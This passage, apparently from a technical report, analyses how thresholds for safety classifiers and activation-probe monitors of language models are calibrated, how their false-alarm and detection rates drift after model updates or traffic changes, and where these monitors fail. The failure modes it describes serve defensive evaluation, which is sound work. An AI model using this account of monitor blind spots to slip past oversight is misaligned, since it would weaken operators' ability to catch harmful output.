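Suppose a detector has no skill, so harmful and benign prompts have the same distribution of scores. Its true J is 0 at every threshold. In a sample of m harmful and n benign prompts, however, chance will leave a few more harmful than benign prompts above some score, and Youden's rule looks for the threshold where this gap is largest. Statisticians call the largest gap the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. In large samples,

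P(best J > x) ≈ exp(−2x²·mn/(m + n))

Integrating this over x gives the average:

average best J ≈ √(π/8) · √(1/m + 1/n) ≈ 0.63 · √(1/m + 1/n)

If a useless detector's threshold is chosen to maximize Youden's J on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, its J on those same prompts will average 0.084. About one such detector in twenty will reach 0.17. On new prompts, the expected J is 0.

The bias depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. It falls to 0.03 with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, but is 0.14 with 20 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts. Collecting more benign prompts in the second case would hardly change the bias.

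Good detectors are affected less, because J changes little near its peak. Detector A's best possible J is 0.683. If we choose its threshold using 100 prompts of each kind, a large-sample approximation gives an average J of about 0.71 on those prompts and 0.67 on new ones. Kezins and colleagues used the same number of ToxiGen records. A bias of this size would not change their main results, but it could reverse a close comparison.

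AUPRC uses every threshold, so it avoids the bias from choosing one on the test data, but choosing the model with the highest AUPRC still introduces bias. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a detector and measures each one's AUPRC with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 values will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 0.037, above the true AUPRC. Testing all 20 on the same prompts makes their errors similar, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess. The developer can remove this bias by picking the winner on one set of prompts and reporting its AUPRC on another. The same bias and remedy apply to picking the layer that a probe reads.

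### How far the realised FPR can miss its target

The number of benign calibration prompts determines how closely the FPR will match the target. If a prompt is drawn at random from benign traffic and scores never tie, the share of that traffic scoring higher than the prompt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A calibration split with n benign prompts therefore gives n uniform random numbers, and the highest-scoring prompt has the smallest number.

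Put the threshold at the r-th largest benign score and flag only scores strictly above it. The FPR on future traffic is then the r-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a beta distribution:

FPR ~ Beta(r, n + 1 − r), with mean r/(n + 1)

The formula doesn't depend on the detector, so it applies equally to a probe and a large guard model. The next table uses it for a target FPR of 1%, with r equal to 1% of n. Each range covers the middle 95% of possible calibration splits. The last two columns apply the FPR range to a million prompts, 1% of them harmful, and to detector A.

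| Benign calibration prompts | r | FPR | False alarms per million prompts | TPR of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.12% to 2.8% | 1,200 to 27,300 | 15% to 53% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.48% to 1.7% | 4,800 to 16,800 | 28% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.81% to 1.2% | 8,100 to 11,900 | 34% to 40% |

If two teams each calibrated the same detector to the same target FPR on their own sample of 200 benign prompts, one could get twenty times as many false alarms as the other. With ten thousand prompts, the FPR falls within about 20% of the target, provided that later traffic resembles the calibration data. Thresholds set on WildChat, for instance, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign prompts from a second chat collection.

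The average FPR in the table is just under 1%. A common alternative is the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of the calibration prompts. With 200 prompts, this allows two flags, so r is 3 and the average FPR is 1.5%. The FPR exceeds 1% in about two thirds of cases.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this rule in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using the same two score distributions as detector A. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples, about half of them negative, and for each one chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR within 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Averaging the measured FPR over five parts of the data (cross-validation) did no better.

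The test split also adds noise. If the calibration and test splits each have 1,000 benign prompts and r is 10, the number of false alarms on the test split will be between 3 and 20 about 96% of the time. So if the evaluator expected 10 false alarms and got 18, that is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

Karne and Balaji's robot study set its threshold on very few negatives. They attached harmful reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove to burn a cat's paws, and wrote a harmless control for each. They trained probes to separate openly harmful instructions from controls, holding out one task at a time, and set the threshold for a 1% FPR on the 40 to 47 harmless instructions from the remaining tasks. With so few, the threshold was in effect the highest harmless score. Even for ideal calibration data, the beta formula with r = 1 and n = 40 gives an average FPR of 2.4%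 and a range from 0.06% to 8.8%.

For one held-out task, a probe flagged 6 of the 10 controls. The small sample alone does not explain this. If the controls had come from the same population as the 40 or more instructions used to set the threshold, the chance of six or more scoring above all of those instructions would be about 1 in 75,000 at most. The probable cause is that the probe had trained on most of those instructions and learned to score them near zero, which put the threshold at 0.0009. Karne and Balaji describe their probe thresholds as noisy and the resulting rates as only indicative.

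### Guarantees on the FPR

An operator who has promised to keep the FPR below 1% may not accept a rule that breaks the promise about half the time. Tong and colleagues turn the beta distribution into a safer rule. The operator chooses a limit α for the FPR and a small probability δ of exceeding it, and takes the largest r for which

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

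Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts from n. The threshold ends up too low when fewer than r calibration prompts come from the highest-scoring fraction α of benign traffic, and the sum is the probability of this happening. With tied scores, the sum is an upper bound on the probability of too low a threshold rather than its exact value. The approach is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians who framed hypothesis tests as minimising one error rate while capping the other.

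The strictest choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score. The FPR at that threshold exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the rule needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) benign prompts to guarantee the limit with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, an FPR limit of 1% requires 299 prompts and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

The safety margin lowers the share of harmful prompts caught, but this loss shrinks with more data. With 299 prompts, the average FPR is only 0.33%, at which A catches 24% of harmful prompts. With 1,000 it is 0.50% and A catches 28%, and with 10,000 it is 0.84% and A catches 35%. At an FPR of exactly 1%, A would catch 37%.

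Conformal calibration gives a weaker guarantee: it limits the FPR only on average over calibration splits. A new benign prompt is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking with the n calibration prompts, so it scores above the r-th largest calibration score with probability r/(n + 1). The method sets the threshold at that score, using the largest r that keeps the probability at or below α. The thresholds in the table of FPR ranges all meet this guarantee, yet their FPR exceeds 1% in 40% to 49% of cases.

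In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied conformal calibration to classifiers that screen emails for phishing. At a prevalence of 2%, calibration removed 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails for a BERT classifier (95% interval 10 to 43). Some language models they tested gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so many emails tied. The guarantee still holds with ties if the system flags only scores strictly above the threshold, but it may then have to leave a whole block of tied prompts unflagged and catch much less harm than it could within the limit.

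A third guarantee uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the measured distribution of scores can be from the true one. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply it to a threshold that flags a share q of m safe calibration examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

FPR ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

At 95% confidence, flagging 1% of 1,000 examples guarantees only that the FPR is below 5.3%. With 10,000 examples the limit is 2.4%. The next table compares the three methods for an FPR of 1%.

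| Method | Promise | Fewest benign prompts | Flags allowed among 1,000 | Flags allowed among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | At most 1% on average | 99 | 9 | 99 |
| Neyman-Pearson | At most 1% with 95% confidence | 299 | 4 | 83 |
| Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz | At most 1% with 95% confidence, whichever threshold is chosen | 18,445 | None possible | None possible |

The last method is so demanding because it covers every threshold at once with the same margin of error. That margin must be large enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest, even though a guardrail's threshold lies far out in the tail. The extra coverage is useful if the operator wants to look at the calibration scores before deciding how strict to be. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee holds only for a value of r fixed beforehand, so trying several values and keeping the most convenient one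 invalidates it. The Neyman-Pearson rule is much better for an operator who writes the rule down before looking at the scores and then follows it.

Chen, Kur and colleagues offer their bound as an option for deployment. In their own experiments, they read the TPR at a fixed FPR from held-out ROC curves instead of setting a threshold on separate data. They were testing whether a detector can work without harmful training examples. One of their methods represents a language model's activations with a small number of active features, groups safe examples into clusters, and scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Across six language models, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 26% to 68% of harmful examples, while a probe trained on harmful examples caught 88% to 96%.

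They also found that an overall FPR can hide large differences between kinds of benign input. For Llama-3-8B, they examined 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples each. The threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples overall flagged no safe examples in 71 of these clusters and more than half of them in 7. All three guarantees cover only the overall rate, so they would not protect users whose ordinary requests fall into one of those seven clusters. Chen, Kur and colleagues propose rescaling the scores within each cluster, using a small labelled sample that they leave out of the evaluation.

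Limiting the FPR does not limit the share of harmful prompts missed, as they point out. An operator who is more worried about misses can apply the same rules to harmful prompts. Kezins and colleagues' "pessimistic" threshold was the lowest score among 100 harmful records. If those records are independent draws from the harmful prompts that the detector will face, and the detector was not trained on them, such a threshold catches at least 97% of those prompts with 95% confidence. It usually also causes many more false alarms.

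The guarantees all require the calibration prompts to represent future traffic. The Neyman-Pearson and Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz calculations also assume that prompts are drawn independently, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their rule. For example, filling each of 30 templates in ten ways produces 300 prompts, but these may provide little more information than 30 independent prompts. When benign prompts are plentiful, a simple remedy is to keep only one prompt from each family of related prompts in the calibration split.

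When held-out benign prompts are scarce, an evaluator can assume a shape for the score distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset where the rule needs 59 held-out patients of one type for a 5% error limit, but only 31 exist. Their alternative assumes normally distributed data and has no minimum sample size. This is risky for a guardrail because the threshold depends on the extreme tail of the benign scores, where a small sample gives almost no way to check the assumption.

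### How many prompts the test split needs

The number of harmful test prompts limits how precisely an evaluator can measure TPR. With m independent harmful prompts and a threshold fixed beforehand, an approximate 95% interval is

TPR ± 1.96 · √(TPR·(1 − TPR)/m)

Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 75 of the 133 harmful Taiwanese prompts, or 56%, so its TPR on similar prompts could plausibly be from 48% to 65%. When the TPR is near 50%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires 385 harmful prompts, and estimating it to within 2 points requires 2,401.

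Comparing detectors takes more harmful prompts. At an FPR of 1%, detector A catches 37% of harmful prompts and detector B catches 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference on separate sets of prompts, an evaluator would need about 950 harmful prompts for each detector. Testing both detectors on the same prompts usually takes fewer, because the evaluator can count the prompts that only one detector caught.

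The approximate formula fails when counts are close to zero, as false alarms often are. An exact interval uses the binomial distribution to find the rates at which a count as extreme as the observed one would not be surprising. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives false-alarm counts for three guardrails on 1,805 benign prompts:

| Guardrail | Benign prompts flagged | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
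| Llama Guard | 33 | 1.83% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| GradSafe | 3 | 0.17% | 0.03% to 0.48% |
| JBShield | 1 | 0.06% | 0.001% to 0.31% |

Llama Guard clearly flags more benign prompts than the other two. The data don't establish which of those two has the lower true rate, even though one measured rate is three times the other. A count of zero doesn't establish an FPR of zero either. JBShield flagged none of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts in this collection, but its FPR could still be as high as 0.37%. Karne and Balaji make the same point about monitors that flagged none of 51 instructions, where the true rate could be as high as 7%.

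All these intervals are wider when the test examples come in families of related variants. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that screens the outputs of AI agents for suspicious text. Its 192 legitimate test replies came from 24 request templates, and its 72 attacks came from 12 ways of framing a request, with six variants each. To compute intervals, the study drew templates and framings at random with replacement, keeping all the replies or attacks from each one together.

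If 192 replies form 24 families of eight and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the replies contain about as much information as 43 independent ones (192/(1 + 7 × 0.5)). A measured rate of 36% would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points instead of 7.

The study fixed its threshold rule before collecting data and set the threshold using only legitimate calibration replies. On the test replies, the guardrail raised 15 false alarms out of 192 (8%) for one agent model and 69 out of 192 (36%) for another. Evaluators have to measure the realised FPR because the same procedure led to such different rates.

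An interval computed with the threshold held fixed, as in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, also leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold. Such an interval is appropriate for describing one frozen system. To estimate how well the method would perform if someone else calibrated it, an evaluator has to resample the calibration data as well.

Karne and Balaji reset their guard models' thresholds on 71 benign robot instructions so that each model flagged one of the 71. They then looked at the runs in which the instruction only implied the harm. In 58% of all these runs (interval 25% to 75%), the robot completed the task and the guard model WildGuard did not flag the instruction. For another guard model, Qwen3Guard, the figure was 90% (interval 44% to 98%).

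They also loosened the thresholds until each guard flagged 7 of the 71 instructions (9.9%). At those thresholds, WildGuard flagged 5 of the 51 harmless controls and Qwen3Guard flagged 13. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the controls under a stricter reading of its verdicts, which also counts "controversial" as unsafe and has its own threshold.

### A budget for false alarms in AERIC

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's activations while the model writes an answer. The monitor scores each token, smooths the scores over time and flags the answer when the smoothed score reaches a threshold. The developers wanted it to react early, so among the thresholds that flag at most 10% of safe calibration answers, they chose the one that flags the most harmful answers within their first 16 tokens.

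Lowering the threshold can only add flags of either kind, so in practice the rule takes the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. The developers used examples from FineHarm, a dataset that marks where an answer becomes harmful, with 1,024 for training, 256 for calibration and 256 for testing. The calibration results for two language models, with budgets of 5% and 10%, were as follows:

| Language model | Budget | Threshold | Safe answers flagged | Harmful answers flagged within 16 tokens |
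|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 2.39 | 4.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 1.39 | 10.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5% | 3.56 | 4.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10% | 2.66 | 9.5% | 78.9% |

Halving the budget lowers early detection by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. The thresholds also differ between the two language models, so an operator who changes the model cannot keep the old threshold. All these rates come from the data used to set the thresholds, so the rates on new answers could be higher or lower.

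The developers kept the 10% thresholds fixed and tested the monitor on two collections of harmful requests. On 320 requests from HarmBench, it flagged 59% of Qwen's answers and 36% of Gemma's within 16 tokens. On 584 requests from SocialHarmBench, it flagged 64% of Qwen's and 68% of Gemma's. All four rates are lower than on the calibration data. With 320 requests the margin of error is about 5 points, so the drop from 90% to 59% is too large to be due to chance.

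Neither collection contains benign prompts, so these tests can't measure the actual FPR, which makes it hard to compare AERIC with other guards. Within 64 tokens, AERIC flagged 64% of Qwen's answers to the HarmBench requests, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, another token-by-token guard model, flagged 11%. But AERIC's threshold allowed it to flag a tenth of the safe calibration answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream used its built-in classification, which may flag far fewer safe answers.

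With Qwen, AERIC had a small lead in AUROC on two other test sets that do include safe answers (0.714 against 0.683, and 0.858 against 0.822). Much of the large gap on HarmBench may therefore come from a looser threshold. Running both monitors on the same held-out safe answers, with thresholds set for the same FPR, would show how much the threshold contributes to that gap.

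## When traffic or the model changes

A carefully calibrated threshold can be wrong a month later if users start asking for different things or the developer updates the language model whose activations a probe reads. Either change can multiply the false-positive rate, which is the fraction of benign prompts whose scores reach the threshold. AUROC may barely change, because it depends only on how harmful prompts rank against benign ones.

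### Shifted and stretched scores

Detector A's threshold for an FPR of 1% is 2.33. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to every score. This doesn't change the order of the prompts, so the ROC curve, AUROC and AUPRC stay the same. But 3.4% of benign prompts now reach the old threshold, and the TPR rises from 0.37 to 0.57. In a million prompts, 10,000 of them harmful, A catches about 2,000 more harmful prompts and flags about 23,700 more benign ones.

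If the update subtracts 0.5 instead, the FPR falls to 0.24% and the TPR to 0.20. Users complain less, so the operator may not notice that the detector now misses four fifths of the harmful prompts.

An update can also change the spread of the scores. If only the benign scores spread out, by a factor of 1.2 around the same mean, the FPR at the old threshold becomes 2.6% and the TPR stays at 0.37. The ranking does get worse in this case, because some benign prompts move above harmful ones. But AUROC falls only from 0.921 to 0.900, even though false alarms more than double.

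The same shift raises the FPR by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. Adding 0.5 to A's scores multiplies an FPR of 5% by 2.5, an FPR of 1% by 3.4 and an FPR of 0.1% by 4.8, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks proportionally faster further from the mean. Guardrails for rare harm usually need a low FPR, so they are especially sensitive to such shifts.

### Frozen probes after a model update

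A guard model that reads only text gives a prompt the same score whichever language model it protects. A probe reads the protected model's activations, so its scores can change when that model changes.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the old probes on the new activations. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. Across all updates, the median losses for the harmful-prompt probes were 0.024 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in TPR at 1% FPR.

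Duan did not report how the FPR changed at a threshold set before the update. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this for 18 cases in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Each case was a public model update tested on one dataset. They trained a linear probe on the older version of the model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign calibration prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the newer version. They averaged the results over 1,000 calibration splits to reduce the influence of any one split.

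Most of the nine cases in the first phase compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version trained to follow instructions. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second phase had nine further updates, nearly all to models that already followed instructions. The FPR at least doubled in two of these, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other six. For a selection of cases, the second and third columns of the next table show the FPR after the update as a multiple of the FPR before it, for thresholds set to flag 1% and 5% of benign prompts.

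| Update | FPR ratio, 1% target | FPR ratio, 5% target | TPR at the 1% threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
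| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise, in the first row, took the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the benign scores were normally distributed and kept their spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause this. AUROC fell by 0.0058, its largest change across all the cases. The TPR doubled, so a developer who rechecked only the TPR would have thought the update improved the probe.

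The last row shows the opposite failure. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value and the probe caught half as many harmful prompts, but its AUROC fell by only 0.004. Under Duan's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 probes met either condition.

Shire and Kim then asked whether a shift and a stretch, like those in the detector A example, could explain the changes. They took the benign scores from before each update, shifted and stretched them to match the mean and standard deviation after it, and counted how many reached the threshold. In the second phase, the resulting FPR ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual ratio in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. They had recorded their predictions for this test in their own repository before seeing any evaluation scores.

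The FPR hardly changed in many of those 63 combinations, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the calculation came close in 17. Shifting the scores without stretching them came close in only 9, so the change in spread matters too. The calculation uses the updated model's scores on the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces, so it can explain a change only after the update exists.

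The data used to update a model may also affect how far the FPR moves from its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on different data and measured this error, averaging over layers on a logarithmic scale. The FPR was off by a factor of about 1.6 after 25 training steps on general instructions, and by a factor of about 10 after 25 steps on safety data. Longer training did not increase the error. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but each result comes from a single training run.

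### What the two phases can show

The study shows that a probe's FPR can change by a large factor while its AUROC stays nearly constant. Hardware probably doesn't explain the change, because when Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of GPU, the FPR differed by less than 0.3% of its value.

The study can't show that turning a base model into an assistant is riskier than a later update, because the two phases differed in other ways. The FPR left its limits in eight of nine cases in the first phase and three of nine in the second. Both versions of each model received the bare prompt in the first phase, while in the second the instruction-following models received it inside their chat template, the standard text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The first phase also used mostly prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the second used only WildGuardMix. A written rule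 determined which updates were tested in the second phase, but no such rule survives for the first, so its updates may be unrepresentative.

Even within the second phase, the causes are hard to separate. Both updates that at least doubled the FPR also changed the text around the user's prompt. Llama 3.1, for instance, adds a default system message that Llama 3 lacks. When Shire and Kim took activations from the last position in the template instead of averaging over the user's message, neither update doubled the FPR, and the Llama update at least halved it. This analysis also selected new layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the position.

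An operator who installs a new model gets its weights and template together, and has to recheck the threshold whichever of them changed the scores. Detection collapsed in one case in the study, so this can happen after an update, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often. All the models tested had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

### When the benign prompts change

A threshold can also fail when the model stays the same. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained two probes on the language model Vicuna-7B, one reading a middle layer and one an early layer. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a corpus of 805 general instructions, then applied it to other prompts, including the benign prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, which are counterparts to its harmful ones.

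| Prompts | Flagged by middle-layer probe | Flagged by early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, the calibration corpus | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard negatives | 15% | 1% |
| JailbreakBench, benign | 26% | 7% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 89% | 21% |

The middle-layer probe's TPR of 89% comes from the benchmark's harmful prompts, but its FPR of 1.8% comes from benign prompts in the calibration corpus. At the same threshold, the FPR on the benchmark's own benign prompts is 26%. The benchmark has only 100 benign prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 18% to 35%, but that is still at least ten times the rate on the calibration corpus.

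The FPR in real use depends on the mix. If a share h of benign traffic resembles the benchmark prompts and the rest resembles the general instructions, then

FPR = (1 − h) · 1.8% + h · 26%

When h is 10%, the FPR is 4.2%. False alarms could double when a service opens to security researchers or nurses, even though most of its users ask the same things as before.

The early-layer probe's FPR varied less, but it was a poor detector. Its AUROC was 0.643 for telling harmful prompts from benign ones and 0.866 for telling two harmless collections apart, so it had mostly learned to recognise topics. A steady FPR is therefore not evidence that a detector recognises harm.

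A model update can also increase false positives more on some benign prompts than on others. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on WildGuardMix rose by 17%. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts worded like dangerous ones, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts as before. An operator who checked only WildGuardMix would have missed this larger increase.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found similar failures in models that judge images. They asked seven models whether an input was unsafe and computed a score from the first token's probability. They tested three versions of the score: one averaged over 15 wordings of the question, and two from single wordings chosen by different rules. For each version, they set a threshold to flag at most 5% of the safe examples in the training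 part of the dataset UnsafeBench.

On the test part of UnsafeBench, the average FPR over the seven models was between 5.4% and 6.0%, depending on the version of the score. On a second dataset, HoliSafe-Bench, it was between 16.2% and 17.4%. With the score averaged over 15 wordings, the FPR of individual models on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 2.6% to 27.0%.

Even a single model's FPR could be too low or too high, depending on the wording. With one wording, MiniCPM-V flagged 1.4% of the safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench and 8% of the unsafe ones. With another, it flagged 52% of the safe inputs and 73% of the unsafe ones. A fixed safety margin, such as calibrating to a 2% FPR when the limit is 5%, would not protect an operator against changes this large, and it would make detection worse where the FPR was already too low.

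Weng and colleagues also used labelled UnsafeBench examples to convert the scores into more accurate probabilities, then set new thresholds for the same 5% target. With these thresholds, the average FPR on HoliSafe-Bench was 19.5% for a single wording and 17.4% for the 15-wording average. The conversion did not change the 17.4% figure because it kept the inputs in the same order by averaged score, so a threshold chosen on the same training data flags the same inputs.

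The two datasets differ in their inputs as well as their safe examples. UnsafeBench contains only images, while HoliSafe-Bench pairs each image with a text query, so the model was also asked a different question. We can't tell from the study how much of the rise came from each difference.

### Three changes in traffic

The share of harmful prompts in traffic can change, and so can the kind of benign prompts or the kind of harmful prompts. The next table shows the effect of each change separately on detector A, with its threshold fixed at 2.33. Harmful prompts make up 1% of traffic except in the second row. The last row repeats the model update that adds 0.5 to every score.

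| Change | FPR | TPR | AUROC | Precision | Flags per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 | 27% | 13,600 |
| Prevalence falls to 0.1% | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 | 3.6% | 10,400 |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 37% | 0.856 | 10% | 37,300 |
| Harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 1.0% | 20% | 0.856 | 17% | 11,900 |
| Model update raises all scores by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.921 | 14% | 39,300 |

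A change in prevalence alone affects precision, F1 and AUPRC but not TPR, FPR, Youden's index or AUROC. The detector works as well as before, but the operator may still want a different threshold, because the one with the lowest expected loss depends on prevalence.

New kinds of benign prompts change the FPR, which in turn changes Youden's index, AUROC, AUPRC and precision. The TPR at the old threshold stays the same, but the TPR at a fixed FPR of 1% changes because the threshold has to move to maintain that FPR.

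New kinds of harmful prompts change the TPR and every measure that depends on it, but not the FPR, so tests on benign prompts cannot reveal the change. For example, an operator would have needed labelled harmful examples to notice the AERIC monitor's drop in early detection on HarmBench.

AUROC falls to 0.856 whether benign scores rise, which causes many more false alarms, or harmful scores fall, which causes many more misses. The operator can tell which has happened by looking at the false-positive and false-negative rates separately.

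### Checking whether the FPR has moved

The flag rate, the share of all prompts that the detector flags, is the easiest metric to monitor. When harm is rare, most flags are usually false alarms, so a sudden rise in the flag rate often means that the FPR has risen. It can also mean a wave of attacks, and reading a random sample of flagged prompts will usually show which it is. The flag rate is a poor way to detect better-disguised attacks. In the table, A's TPR falls by nearly half while its flags fall only from 13,600 to 11,900.

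After a model update, the operator can run the stored calibration prompts through the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. This needs no new labels. Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update and layer from their first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the FPR on separate prompts at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged combinations detected | Undamaged combinations cleared |
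|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Count of stored benign prompts at the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| FPR estimated from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The estimate in the third row treats the benign scores as normal. With threshold T, and with mean μ and standard deviation σ before (0) and after (1) the update, it is

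FPR ratio ≈ (1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)) / (1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀))

The check raises an alarm when this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It uses every stored score, while the direct count depends on the few near the threshold, so the check might help when the operator has stored few prompts. It had no clear advantage in this comparison, and unlike the direct count, it assumes a normal distribution. The general test in the last row reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including ones far below the threshold that cause no false alarms, so it raised an alarm for nearly half of the undamaged combinations.

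These checks are inexact, partly because an FPR of around 1% has considerable sampling error when it is estimated from a few hundred or a thousand benign prompts. Stored prompts also show only the effect of the model, so the operator has to score recent prompts as well to see whether traffic has changed. If the FPR is on target for the stored prompts but too high for recent benign ones, users are sending different prompts.

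### Resetting the threshold

An operator can correct the threshold by scoring fresh benign prompts that represent current traffic and applying the original rule to those scores. The operator then needs to measure TPR again on labelled harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tested rescoring and resetting the threshold, but not remeasuring TPR, on the nine cases of their first phase, using 1,000 stored or 1,000 fresh benign prompts each time. The average FPR returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target with either set. Both sets came from the same population as the test prompts, so the result doesn't cover an operator whose stored prompts no longer resemble the traffic.

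The fresh sample has to include prompts that the guardrail blocked. If the logs contain only the prompts it let through, the sample will lack the highest-scoring benign prompts and the new threshold will be too low.

The sample used to set the threshold also has to leave out harmful prompts, which are few but concentrated among the highest scores. If A's operator treated all traffic as benign and flagged the top 1%, the true FPR would be 0.7% and the TPR would fall from 37% to 32%. Reviewers need to label only the highest-scoring prompts, because the rest don't affect the threshold. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, they could read down from the highest score until they had found 99 benign prompts, which is 1% of the benign total. For detector A, they would read about 136 prompts.

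Keeping the flag rate constant requires no labels, but it fails when prevalence changes. Shire and Kim tested it on traffic in which the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% in the old sample to 5% in the new one. The FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the TPR on Aegis 2.0 prompts fell to between 21% and 23%. The extra harmful prompts filled more of the fixed flag quota, which raised the threshold and made the guardrail more permissive as attacks increased.

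Duan recommends another repair, which maps the new model's activations back to where the old model's were and keeps the probe unchanged. In Duan's tests this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, judged by AUROC. Shire and Kim found that it did not reliably restore the FPR. In their first phase, the FPR at the old threshold was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one way of fitting the map, and in six of the nine with another. An operator using this method still has to check the threshold afterwards.

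The labelled harmful prompts for the last step should include the old test set, to measure how the model update changed detection, and recent examples, to check whether the detector catches what people are sending now.

### What a new threshold cannot restore

Changing the threshold moves the detector along its current ROC curve. If an update has shifted all the scores equally, the curve is unchanged, and a new threshold can restore both the old FPR and the old TPR. If the benign scores have spread out by a factor of 1.2, A's threshold has to rise to 2.79 to bring its FPR back to 1%, and A then catches 21% of harmful prompts instead of 37%.

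A smaller loss of this kind followed the Mistral update that raised the FPR to 15%. After the reset, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cases of the first phase, the TPR after the reset was close to or above its old value.

When the probe's ranking of prompts has itself become much worse, as it often did after fine-tuning in Duan's experiments, the operator has to repair or replace the probe. Duan found that retraining a probe on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost AUROC, which suggests that the model still represented the difference between harmful and benign prompts, but in a different way.

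Resetting the FPR also doesn't help detect new kinds of harmful prompts. If A's harmful scores have fallen by 0.5, the rule gives the same threshold as before because the benign scores haven't changed. The operator can get the old TPR of 37% back by lowering the threshold to 1.83, but the FPR then rises to 3.4%. To avoid that trade-off, the operator needs a detector that recognises the new attacks, which usually means training on examples of them.

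## Combining scores from several layers

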